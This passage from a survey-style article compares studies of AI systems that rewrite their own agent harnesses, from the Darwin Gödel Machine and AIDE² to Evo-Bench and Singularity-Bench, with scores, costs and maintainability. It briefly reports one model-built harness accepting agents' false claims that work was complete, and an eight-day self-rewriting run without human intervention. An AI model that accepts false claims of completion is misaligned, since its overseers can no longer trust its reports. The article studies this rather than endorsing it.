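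Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the first agent's 20.0%. SWE-bench tasks often involve editing several files in a large project, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file, so the SWE-bench run may have been more likely to produce tools that are useful elsewhere.

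### Making the whole improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change every part of its own improver. Its agents could change how they carried out a feature request, but o1, using a fixed prompt, decided what to request. For this reason, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes the system's updates as joint work between the agent and a separate teacher.

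The system also assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing code, which is far more plausible when the task is coding than when it is writing poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by putting a task agent and an improver into one program and letting the improver edit all of it, including itself. The improver receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and chooses what to change. *Hyperagents* keeps the archive, and in the main experiments the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed.

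The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. It did better than the old one outside coding, where one task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and another was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's performance during training. Over 100 rounds, its median test score rose from 0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robotics. With the improver frozen, it scored 0 on paper review and 0.213 on robotics. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both because its fixed prompt was about coding. After researchers rewrote that prompt by hand for the new tasks, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the difference from the new system was no longer statistically significant.

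The paper-review scores exaggerate the amount of learning. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early gain came from learning to use the right one.

The improvers added two kinds of record-keeping on their own. One was a tracker that logged every version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than older ones. The other was a notebook, in which one improver recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the improver noted that the previous change had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for rejection. A human engineer would keep similar notes, which are useful for almost any task.

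### Changing the evidence behind each edit

The *Self-Harness* improver groups similar failures before proposing a change, because a single failure can mislead. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't do this, and each of its edits starts from one failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a paper from August, tried to supply better evidence from the records already in the archive. Their system uses three kinds of edit:

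- An edit based on one failed task, as before.
- An edit based on the same agent's records from two tasks. If it failed both in a similar way, the cause is more likely to be in the harness than in either task.
- An edit based on two agents from different branches of the archive that attempted the same task. If one succeeded, the other studies how and adapts the method to its own code. The system doesn't copy code across.

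A simplified model in the paper shows why comparisons might help. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the harness and fails because one of them is faulty. An improver that sees only this failure and picks a part at random has a one in ten chance of choosing the faulty one. If a second task fails because of the same fault but uses only three of those parts, the improver can choose among those three, and its chance rises to one in three. This assumes that the two failures have a common cause, which an improver has to judge from the records.

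The experiments compared the Mendel system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Both systems used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each was allowed 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the first agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley system 77.9% and the Mendel system 93.2%. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the scores in the same order were 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%, so the Mendel system led by only three tasks. The agents evolved on Polyglot also attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The first agent scored 16.7% there, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%.

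The ablation results are odd, though. The Mendel system scored 79.7% on Polyglot without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between branches. Huxley, which makes neither comparison, scored 77.9%. Either each comparison is of little use without the other, or scores vary a lot from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many runs they could repeat, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

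*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising result from a system that never runs its candidate agents on benchmark tasks during the search. The system writes several modifications of the same parent, reads the resulting code, and combines the changes that seem compatible. Its only tests check that the new agent runs and that its basic functions work. On 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, it improved its first agent from 60.0% to 85.6%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%. The Darwin run took 8.8 times as long as the evaluation-free one.

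This suggests that current models have already learned much of what makes a good coding harness and can apply it without being shown which version scored best. Testing is still necessary, since performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed even the basic checks.

### AIDE² and its eight-day run

Srikanth and colleagues, from the company Weco AI, applied the approach to agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system grades each new version on three kinds of work: machine-learning engineering, hard combinatorial problems and the design of agent harnesses. It grades them on data that the research agent never sees, and a version replaces the current best only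 if it scores higher.

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. In two further runs, the system kept two and four rewrites. The research agent used the model Gemini 3 Flash throughout.

Some changes affected how the agent searches. The first version always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final version, AIDE₈₅ (the number is the step at which it appeared), chooses among five styles of solution, such as cautious, radical or combined, based on how well each has done. Every five steps, it continues its best solution so far in another style. Other changes dealt with memory. The first version included its full history in most prompts, while AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary and adds recent error messages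 only when at least 15% of its attempts have bugs. On two benchmarks, this made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

AIDE₈₅ also has at least one part that does nothing. It has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution whose high score was a fluke, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on completed runs, it never changed which solution was chosen. They say it is unclear which components drive the agent's performance.

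The gains carried over to four benchmarks that the run did not use, including one on weather forecasting, which none of the original tasks covered. But the gains did not grow steadily, as an earlier version, AIDE₄₇, did better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the four.

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. But the same agent did every rewrite. It was a production agent that Weco's engineers had built over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. In the sense used here, the eight-day run is repeated improvement by a fixed improver. The versions it produced might also have been better improvers, since harness design was one of the graded skills, but testing that required a separate experiment.

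### The test for recursive gain

That experiment gives an earlier and a later improver the same tasks, model, starting harness h₀ and budget of k attempts, and measures for each improver I

gain(I) = (score of the best harness that I makes from h₀) − (score of h₀).

Recursive gain has occurred if the later improver's figure is higher. Both improvers should stay frozen during the test. Otherwise the earlier one could rewrite itself partway through, and the test would compare two changing programs.

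At least four studies have made a comparison of this kind, although only some of them meet all the conditions.

| Study | Earlier improver | Later improver | Result, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Seed | Version from round four | Better on all five new problems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | First agent, frozen | Agents that keep changing | Final score 39% → 50% on SWE-bench, 28% → 38% on Polyglot |
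| AIDE² | The engineers' agent | AIDE₄₇ | Final grade 0.782 → 0.780 |
| Hyperagents | Seed | Version from other tasks | Gain 0.0 → 0.63 |

STOP compared two frozen improvers on the same problems, as the test requires. But the improvers worked on small programs, and success at that is weak evidence about the much larger job of improving an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation involved agents, but the budgets were unequal and the later improver kept changing during the comparison.

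Srikanth and colleagues designed an "ignition test" to answer this question. They had two improvers work on AIDE₄₇, each in three runs of 50 steps. One improver was another copy of AIDE₄₇ and the other was the engineers' agent that had produced it. The average final grades were almost identical. AIDE₄₇ reached that level in about 20 steps and the engineers' agent in about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

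Two features of the design also made a difference hard to find. The experiment compared AIDE₄₇ with a strong agent that engineers had built, and included no run in which the much simpler first version, AIDE₀, did the rewriting. AIDE₄₇ could be a far better improver than AIDE₀ and still only match the engineers' agent. Also, the original run had ended at 0.778, so both improvers may have been approaching the highest grade that these tasks and this model allow.

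虎嗅网's history, published in the same month, concludes that there is not yet enough public evidence of recursive gain. That is a fair reading of AIDE², but the experiment in *Hyperagents* makes it too strong as a general statement. The researchers froze improvers that had evolved on robotics and paper review, then gave them 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain over five runs was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the seed improver.

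The researchers then tested the two halves of the program separately. The evolved improver gained 0.620 when it started from the original task agent, while the seed improver gained only 0.100 when it started from the evolved task agent, though the latter figure varied widely between runs. So nearly all of the benefit came from a better improver, even on a task that had not been used to develop it. Improvers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained 0.0 in the same test, although that system had done well on its own tasks.

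This is the best evidence of recursive gain so far, but the size of the effect is misleading because the starting agent again scored 0 due to the format of its answers. An improver gains nothing until it fixes the format, however good its other changes are, and then gets credit for all the grading ability the model already had. The budget also limited the number of attempts, not the amount of computing, so the two improvers may have used different amounts.

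A longer experiment let the improvers keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds per run. Runs that began with the evolved program reached a median score of 0.640, and runs that began with the seed reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved program gave its runs a large head start, but the runs that began with the seed largely caught up.

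## Are model-built harnesses as good as those engineers build?

Most of the improvement runs so far began with a deliberately sparse harness, so even a large gain could leave the result much worse than what a good engineer would write. Several studies from 2026 set a harder test by comparing model-built harnesses with established ones such as Claude Code and Codex. Harnesses built by the strongest models now come close to the engineered ones and sometimes beat them, but the margins are small, and the outcome depends heavily on the harness the model starts from and the engineered harness used for comparison.

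### One task model, nine improvers

When a model runs in a harness it wrote, a high score could reflect a good harness or just a strong model. To separate the two, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the main experiment of *Evo-Bench*, had the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, do the tasks in every run, while nine models took turns as the improver. Each improver started from a seed harness that offered only a command line and a way to submit an answer. It had at most 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, and it worked inside a fixed harness whose design borrowed from Claude Code.

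During a run, the improver could test its harness on 160 tasks and read the records. Huang and colleagues then froze the last version and ran it on 448 tasks that the improver had never seen. Both sets came from existing benchmarks in three areas:

- Search: BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.
- Office work: GDPval and APEX-Agents, where the agent handles professional documents and spreadsheets.
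- General agent tasks: Claw-Eval, which includes jobs such as handling email. An agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in all three of three attempts.

The engineered reference was really three harnesses, one specialised for each area, all running the same task model.

| Held-out score | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
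| Improved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Engineered | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Search and office work each make up 40% of the overall score, and general tasks make up 20%. With these weights, about 13 of the 16.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained came from search. The seed had no tools for searching the web or reading pages. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for both, along with a cleaner that strips scripts and formatting from a page but keeps its links.

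Performance on office work was much harder to improve. No model raised the score above 41.7, and two slightly lowered it. Huang and colleagues think the models struggled to discover the specialised workflows these tasks need. There was also less improvement to find, since the engineers' harness beat the seed by only 5.5 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol's harness completed 38 of 64 general tasks (59.4%), and the engineers' completed 36 (56.3%). Huang and colleagues call this a milestone, but the gap is only two tasks and each experiment ran only once, so it is safer to treat the result as a draw.

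GPT-5.6 Sol's harness first classifies the task, then loads instructions and tools for that type. For APEX-Agents, it records the file, page and spreadsheet cell behind each piece of evidence, and recalculates the important figures. For general tasks, it includes a guard against sending an email when the user asked only for a draft. Huang and colleagues criticise this routing for avoiding conflicts between areas without finding mechanisms that work in all of them. The engineered reference, however, takes this approach further, with three separate harnesses.

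The choice of tasks probably makes the improvers look better than they are. Huang and colleagues ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and kept only those on which better harnesses tended to score higher. That makes sense for a benchmark of harness-building, but it makes the gap between poor and good harnesses wider than it would be on an ordinary mix of work. Four models wrote the 12 harnesses, and three of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, took the top three places on the leaderboard. The selected tasks may favour the kinds of features those models tend to add.

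### Building from almost nothing

*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a seed that, unlike Evo-Bench's crude but working one, scored zero on every benchmark. It could parse text and keep a list of tools, but it had no loop for calling the model again after an action, no way to track progress and no checks. The models had to build the rest from a few example cases. Each model then ran its own finished harness on 2,207 test instances in four domains.

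Claude Opus 4.8 did best, and its results varied greatly by domain:

| Benchmark | Domain | Opus 4.8's harness | Engineered reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Code | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| BrowseComp | Search | 52.4 | 92.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Writing | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning experiments | 32.9 | 24.0 |

An agent's score on MLE-bench is the percentage of past machine-learning competitions in which it would have won a medal. Overall, Opus scored 67.8 and the references 86.2, while the other five models scored between 22.8 and 55.6. The reference average leaves out MLE-bench, where Opus had its clearest win, so it makes the engineers' lead look somewhat more uniform than it was.

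The models failed despite writing a lot of code. The 18 coding harnesses added a median of 17,111 lines to the seed, but only one saved its progress at regular intervals, which an agent needs if a long job is interrupted. Writing so much code also gives a model many chances to introduce a fault that later breaks a run.

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) set newer models a similar job in November. An agent had six hours to build a coding harness using only Python's standard library. It had no internet access, so it couldn't download an existing harness, and it could use up to five million chat tokens for testing. Three driver models then each had to use the finished harness to write three GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip, and fix two bugs in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. The same drivers also did all five tasks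 in Claude Code.

Opus 5.5's harness scored 0.468, Claude Code 0.438 and Opus 5's harness 0.322. The total gives each of the 15 combinations of task and driver equal weight, which works out as

score = 0.6 × (average kernel score) + 0.4 × (share of bug-fixing runs solved).

Opus 5.5 scored 0.6 × 0.447 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.468, and Claude Code scored 0.6 × 0.507 + 0.4 × 2/6 = 0.438. Claude Code's kernels were better, but Opus 5.5 won because its harness fixed one more bug, with MiniMax M3 as the driver. If that run had failed, Opus 5.5 would have scored 0.40 and lost. Zhou and colleagues reasonably describe the result as near parity.

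The reference may also have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic builds Claude Code for its own models and the drivers included GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3. But some model-built harnesses were much more sensitive to the driver. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working in Codex, wrote a harness that scored 0.366 with MiniMax M3 but 0.094 with GLM 5.3. When GLM's tool call was cut short, the harness copied the invalid text back into the conversation, and the company serving the model rejected every later request. GPT-6.1 Sol's harness scored 0.435 with GLM 5.3 but 0.072 with MiniMax M3, mainly because its final check accepted false claims that the work was complete.

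The models also had help from the kind of engineering they were being compared with, because every agent built its harness inside Claude Code or Codex. Kimi K3 built a harness that scored 0.421 when it worked in Claude Code, almost matching the reference, but only 0.256 when it worked in Codex. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better in Codex, scoring 0.285 compared with 0.076 in Claude Code. Some of that difference could be luck, but the results measure a model together with an engineered harness, so they are weak evidence of what the model could build without one.

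### What an index of 1.25 means

Harness-building is one of six tasks in Singularity-Bench, and the headline result combines them all. For each task, Zhou and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of a system built by engineers, then take the average:

index = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆) / 6, where r = agent's score / human reference's score.

An index of 1 means that the agent equals the references on average. For pre-training the fraction is the other way up, because the measure there is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A failed task counts as zero, and there is no upper limit on a ratio. Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, got the following results:

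| Task | Opus 5.5 | Human reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: train a language model from scratch | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 |
| Mid-training: prepare a model for reinforcement learning | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.82 |
| Post-training: train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.99 |
| Inference: serve a large model to users | 11.52 | 8.18 | 1.41 |
| Harness | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 |
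| Cluster: run 28 models on shared hardware | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 |

The ratios average 1.25. Opus 5.5 beat the engineers' reference on five of the six tasks, and its result on the sixth, post-training, was not statistically distinguishable from theirs. More than half of the average's excess over 1 came from mid-training, and very little came from the harness task.

The other ten agents averaged 0.60, but zeros pulled some agents' averages down sharply. Six of the 11 agents scored zero on the inference task, for example, so 0.60 doesn't mean that the ten were typically 60% as good as the engineers. The index summarizes how well an agent does across AI development, and it's a poor guide to whether that agent can build a harness. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.968, close to human parity overall, with a harness that was only 71% as good as Claude Code.

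### Ahead of Codex on Terminal-Bench

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger win over a harness built by engineers. The system starts with a single tool, the command line, and uses three agents that all run GPT-5.4. One attempts the tasks, another studies the records and writes a report on each task, and the third edits the harness. For every edit, the third agent must name the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. The system checks these predictions against the next round's results and reverses edits that did not work.

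The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds and about 32 hours. Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, scored 71.9%.

This shows that a model can add something useful to a bare harness, but beating Codex required only a small gain, because the seed was already within 2.2 points of it. The seed was also ahead of two other engineered harnesses, Terminus-2 at 62.9% and OpenCode at 47.2%. If Lin and colleagues had chosen OpenCode as their reference, the seed would have won without any improvement. *Harness-Bench* (2026) alone compares seven engineered harnesses that could serve as references.

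The search and the final measurement also used the same 89 tasks, and the system kept the best-scoring version. On the 30 hardest tasks, that version scored 53.3%, compared with 56.7% for Codex. When Lin and colleagues tested the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of 500 tasks, compared with 75.2% for the seed, a difference of two tasks. It also used 12% fewer tokens than the seed.

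Part of the problem was that the improvements interfered with one another. Lin and colleagues added each part of the finished harness to the seed separately. The long-term memory, a set of 12 lessons from earlier failures, raised the score on the hard tasks from 51.7% to 63.3%, well above both Codex and the full harness. But the memory, the system prompt and some of the control code all pushed the agent to recheck its work before finishing, and together they used up turns it needed for long tasks. An engineer could have improved the harness for hard problems by removing some of these parts.

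In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether evolving the harness was the best use of computing power. They ran the same system on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and compared it with trying each task several times. When neither method could see the tests, the original harness averaged 68.2% and the evolved one 67.4%. Running the original harness five times and letting the model pick its best answer gave 72.3%. With access to the tests, the evolved harness scored 69.7% on a single attempt, up from 67.6%. Gains on held-out tasks were also limited.

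This experiment differed from the original in running five rounds instead of ten, making one attempt per task instead of two, and leaving out an agent that had drawn ideas from public material on coding agents. Repeated attempts also multiply the computation needed for every future task, while a better harness could in principle keep improving results. But that advantage depends on the improvement carrying over to new tasks, and this experiment showed little sign that it did. *Agentic Harness Engineering* is not unusual in leaving this untested. *HarnessX* (2026) reports an average gain of 14.5 points across five benchmarks, again measured on the tasks that guided the changes.

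Wang and colleagues found harness evolution more useful in long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to learn the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The improver started from a well-engineered harness and adapted it to each game. With the same budget, the resulting agent did 80% better than one that kept the engineered harness fixed and learned from its previous attempts. On another set of games, the advantage was 11%. Engineers can't prepare a harness for rules they have never seen, and a game gives the improver much more detailed feedback than a single pass or fail.

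### More rounds can make a harness worse

Huang and colleagues report that models in Evo-Bench tended to find a good structure early and then make harmful changes to it. The benchmark scores the last version, which was often not the best one. They base this finding partly on the average of the best score so far in each round, which was highest for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. This measure can show an early peak but can never go down, so it doesn't measure how much damage the later changes did.

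The second part of the HarnessDev experiment gives more direct evidence. The models revised their harnesses for ten rounds using results from a visible set of tasks. Wu and colleagues then tested the versions on held-out tasks, once with the model that had written the harness and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Change in score | Visible tasks | Held-out tasks, own model | Held-out tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
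|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

Qwen and DeepSeek made by far the largest visible gains and kept the smallest share of them. Only Opus's revisions helped both models. Just two of the nine versions that the models declared final matched the best held-out score their creators had reached.

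An improver may keep damaging its harness because it is bad at foreseeing side effects. The editing agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* could usually give a good reason for an edit, but it was poor at predicting what else the edit would change. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix did start passing, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. Only 12% of the tasks it said an edit might break did break, about twice the random rate, and it missed almost nine in ten of the tasks that broke.

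An improved average can also hide a large drop in one area. In another Evo-Bench experiment, GLM-5.2 did the tasks and Qwen3.7-Max revised the harness. The overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7 because search and office work improved, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 with the seed harness to 46.9. Huang and colleagues count this run among their "consistent cross-policy gains".

### Why the verdicts differ

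| Study | Model that built the harness | Starting point | Engineered reference | Model-built vs engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Working loop with a command line | Three specialised harnesses | 46.3 vs 47.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | No working loop | A reference for each benchmark | 67.8 vs 86.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | From scratch | Claude Code | 0.468 vs 0.438 |
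| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Working loop with a command line | Codex | 77.0 vs 71.9 |

Newer models may explain some of the better results, but they can't explain the largest disagreement in the table. In Singularity-Bench, Opus 5 scored 0.322 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.468 with the same task, tools and time limit. Opus 5.5 also spent about four times as much on model calls, so greater skill may not account for all of the improvement. The largest disagreement is between two results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, which finished 18 points behind the engineers in HarnessDev and less than two points behind them in Evo-Bench. GPT-5.4, the oldest of the four models in the table, has the clearest win.

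Differences in the starting point and the engineered reference explain more of the disagreement between HarnessDev and Evo-Bench. In HarnessDev, a model had to write the basic loop before it could score anything, while in Evo-Bench it could add one feature at a time to a working harness. Evo-Bench also ran both model-built and engineered harnesses with the same fairly weak task model, which limited how far ahead a good engineered harness could get. This probably accounts for much of the difference in the search results. The engineered reference was much easier to match in Evo-Bench, where it scored 46.7 on search tasks, half of which were exam questions, than in HarnessDev, where it scored 92.2 on BrowseComp.

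In Xu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash all scored within about a point of Codex or Claude Code on held-out tasks after five rounds of rewriting their own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's 430-line harness also matched Codex on five benchmarks that weren't used to evolve it. These results are strong, and the held-out tasks make them more convincing than the win on Terminal-Bench. But GLM-5.3-Flash had gained less than two points over its seed harness, so Claude Code can't have been more than about three points better than the seed. A model may therefore match the engineers because their harness adds little on the tasks tested, rather than because its own is excellent.

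The kind of task matters because some missing features are much easier to identify than others. An agent that can't open a web page fails in obvious ways, and standard software can fix the problem. A mistake in a financial spreadsheet may produce no error message, and avoiding it may require knowing how accountants check their work. HarnessDev's results for writing and machine-learning experiments fit this pattern less well, but the writing margin was under one point and the MLE-bench reference won medals in only 24% of competitions, so neither result shows that models can beat a very good harness.

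Budget had a smaller and less consistent effect. Huang and colleagues gave two improvers 10, 15 and 20 rounds, with time and steps increased to match, and both did better with each increase, despite the tendency to spoil good work. GPT-5.6 Sol's Evo-Bench run cost more than $500, but GLM-5.2 finished less than three points behind for under $40. Opus 5.5 matched Claude Code after six hours and $85 of model calls, not counting the cost of the hardware and the final tests. A team of engineers would struggle to build a usable coding harness for that price. However, the comparison leaves out most of what a commercial product has to do, because these benchmarks don't test for a clear interface, secure password handling or support for different computer setups.

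## When does hand-written scaffolding give way to model-written scaffolding?

The strongest models now build harnesses that score about as well as engineered ones on some benchmarks, but that alone doesn't tell a team to stop writing its own. The team also has to pay for the harness and repair it when it breaks. "Handover" could therefore refer to any of three points:

- Performance: model-written harnesses match engineers' harnesses on held-out tasks.
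- Cost: a model-written harness is cheaper overall, including the cost of the search that produced it.
- Maintainability: harnesses have become so large or change so fast that engineers can no longer understand or repair them, and only models can do the work.

### Why the three points can come apart

Shah and Kathrotia separate the one-off cost of searching for a harness from the tokens it uses on every later task. If F is the cost of building a harness, c is the cost of running it on one task, and n is the number of tasks, the model-written harness (m) is cheaper than the engineers' (e) when

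Fₘ + n·cₘ < Fₑ + n·cₑ.

Suppose engineers have already built a harness, so Fₑ is zero, and a $500 search finds another that works equally well and costs two cents less per task. The search pays for itself after 25,000 tasks. A search costing $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did, would need 1.1 million. If a new model makes the harness obsolete, the count of tasks starts again from zero. A large software company could reach the cost point within days, while a small laboratory using the same harness might never reach it.

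A model-written harness can also become too long for engineers to maintain before it performs well. In HarnessDev, the coding harnesses that models wrote added a median of 17,111 lines, and the best model still finished well behind the engineers. But in Xu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Codex with 430 lines, which an engineer could read in an afternoon.

Length isn't the only problem. AIDE₈₅ contained a rule that had never affected a result, and its makers discovered this only by replaying finished runs. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng notes that the usual training tasks for coding agents rarely measure maintainability or the burden of future debugging. If the evaluator counts only solved tasks, an improver gains little by keeping a harness readable.

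### The case for handing over

Different models fail in different ways. Shah and Kathrotia found that models given the same starting harness and tasks devise fixes for their own recurring mistakes, and that a fix for one model family can make another perform worse. A loop breaker that steps in after two errors might help a model that gets stuck but interrupt one that usually succeeds on its third try. A team that supports five models on ten kinds of work has 50 combinations to tune, and has to revisit ten of them whenever one model changes. Rerunning an automatic search each time is much easier than having an engineer redo the tuning.

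This argument is weaker if most improvements work for every model. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports that its evolved harness also helped models other than the one used in the search. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a compromise in which models share a harness and each has a small adapter. Engineers could probably keep up with a few small adapters.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) used the history of AI to argue more broadly that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision,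 neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but later stops producing gains and gets in the way.

A hand-written harness contains built-in knowledge of this kind. An instruction to plan before editing, for example, is based on an engineer's belief about how to write software. If Sutton's pattern holds here, automated search should eventually find better harnesses than the ones engineers write by hand.

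But the pattern depends on methods that keep improving with more computation, and harness search hasn't yet been shown to do that. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that giving existing methods more tasks to learn from did not consistently produce a better harness. The search also still relies on human design. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) treats the improvement loop, including its scoring function and its method of diagnosing failures, as a second harness. In the system it describes, engineers designed that loop and kept it fixed.

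Sutton named both search and learning as methods that scale. Learning changes the model's weights, so the bitter lesson could equally be a reason to train a model that needs very little harness.

### Stronger models may need less harness

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested this view on machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench. It started with a model that could only write a script and see its error messages, then added features common in specialised harnesses. Direct access to files and a command line made by far the largest difference. Once the model had that access, adding hand-designed search strategies, helper agents or parallel agents did not improve results by a statistically significant amount. In one comparison, a single agent won medals in 55.7% of competitions, while three agents exchanging messages won them in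 33.3%.

Brilliantov and colleagues' minimal agent, Malena, works in one long session with a few tools for submitting answers and managing jobs. With the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit, it matched or beat four elaborate open-source harnesses on every frontier model tested. One of the four had a higher average than Malena, but only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The researchers suggest that training models to work as coding agents replaces the structure that engineers used to supply.

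The result is evidence against elaborate harnesses, whether people or models write them. But the largest gain came from file and command-line access, which a harness has to provide, so the result doesn't show that a strong model can do without a harness entirely.

*Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a more direct case of a model's weights taking over the work of a harness. Models trained with a harness did as well or better when they later worked without it. On a task of choosing criminal charges, the trained model had learned to recall possible charges and compare them. Restoring the harness interfered with this, because the harness retrieved similar past cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge.

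Some harnesses are harder to absorb into a model through training. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained models on records of their own work inside a harness. In one harness, Qwen3-1.7B solved competition mathematics problems through a tree of 85 calls that combined separate attempts into new solutions. With the harness, the model reached 43.6% accuracy, but when trained to reproduce the process in a single response, it levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way closed the gap.

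Gai and colleagues also proved that some gaps of this kind are unavoidable, using the problem of whether a route connects two points in a network. The harness keeps a list of points already visited and explores outwards by asking the model only whether one point links directly to another. Without the harness, the model has to solve the whole problem itself. A model with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for every network if the length of its written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem in a class that includes this one.

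A larger model or longer reasoning can close the gap, and newer models are often larger and reason for longer. Models also learn simple habits more easily. In another experiment, a model of the same size learned a rule for deleting and rewriting a fixed number of tokens, but not a more complex backtracking search. This may explain why *Training with Harnesses* succeeded, since its harnesses mostly taught short routines such as planning before solving.

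Weng expects models to absorb many harness improvements eventually, but thinks the interface to outside tools and context will remain. She compares this with prompt engineering, where manual tricks mattered less once models became better at following instructions and reasoning, but users still had to specify goals, constraints, context and how to judge the result. A model can learn in training to test its code before finishing, but not that a particular customer's database is off limits until Friday. Weng's prediction rests on an analogy, but models will need to get facts like that from outside however capable they become.

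### Writing updates and benefiting from them

If harnesses remain necessary, it might seem that models will take over writing them once they cross some threshold of ability. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested the relationship between ability and improvement by varying the improver and the task agent separately. For a task model f and an improver e, they define

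gain(f, e) = f's score with the harness that e updates − f's score with the starting harness.

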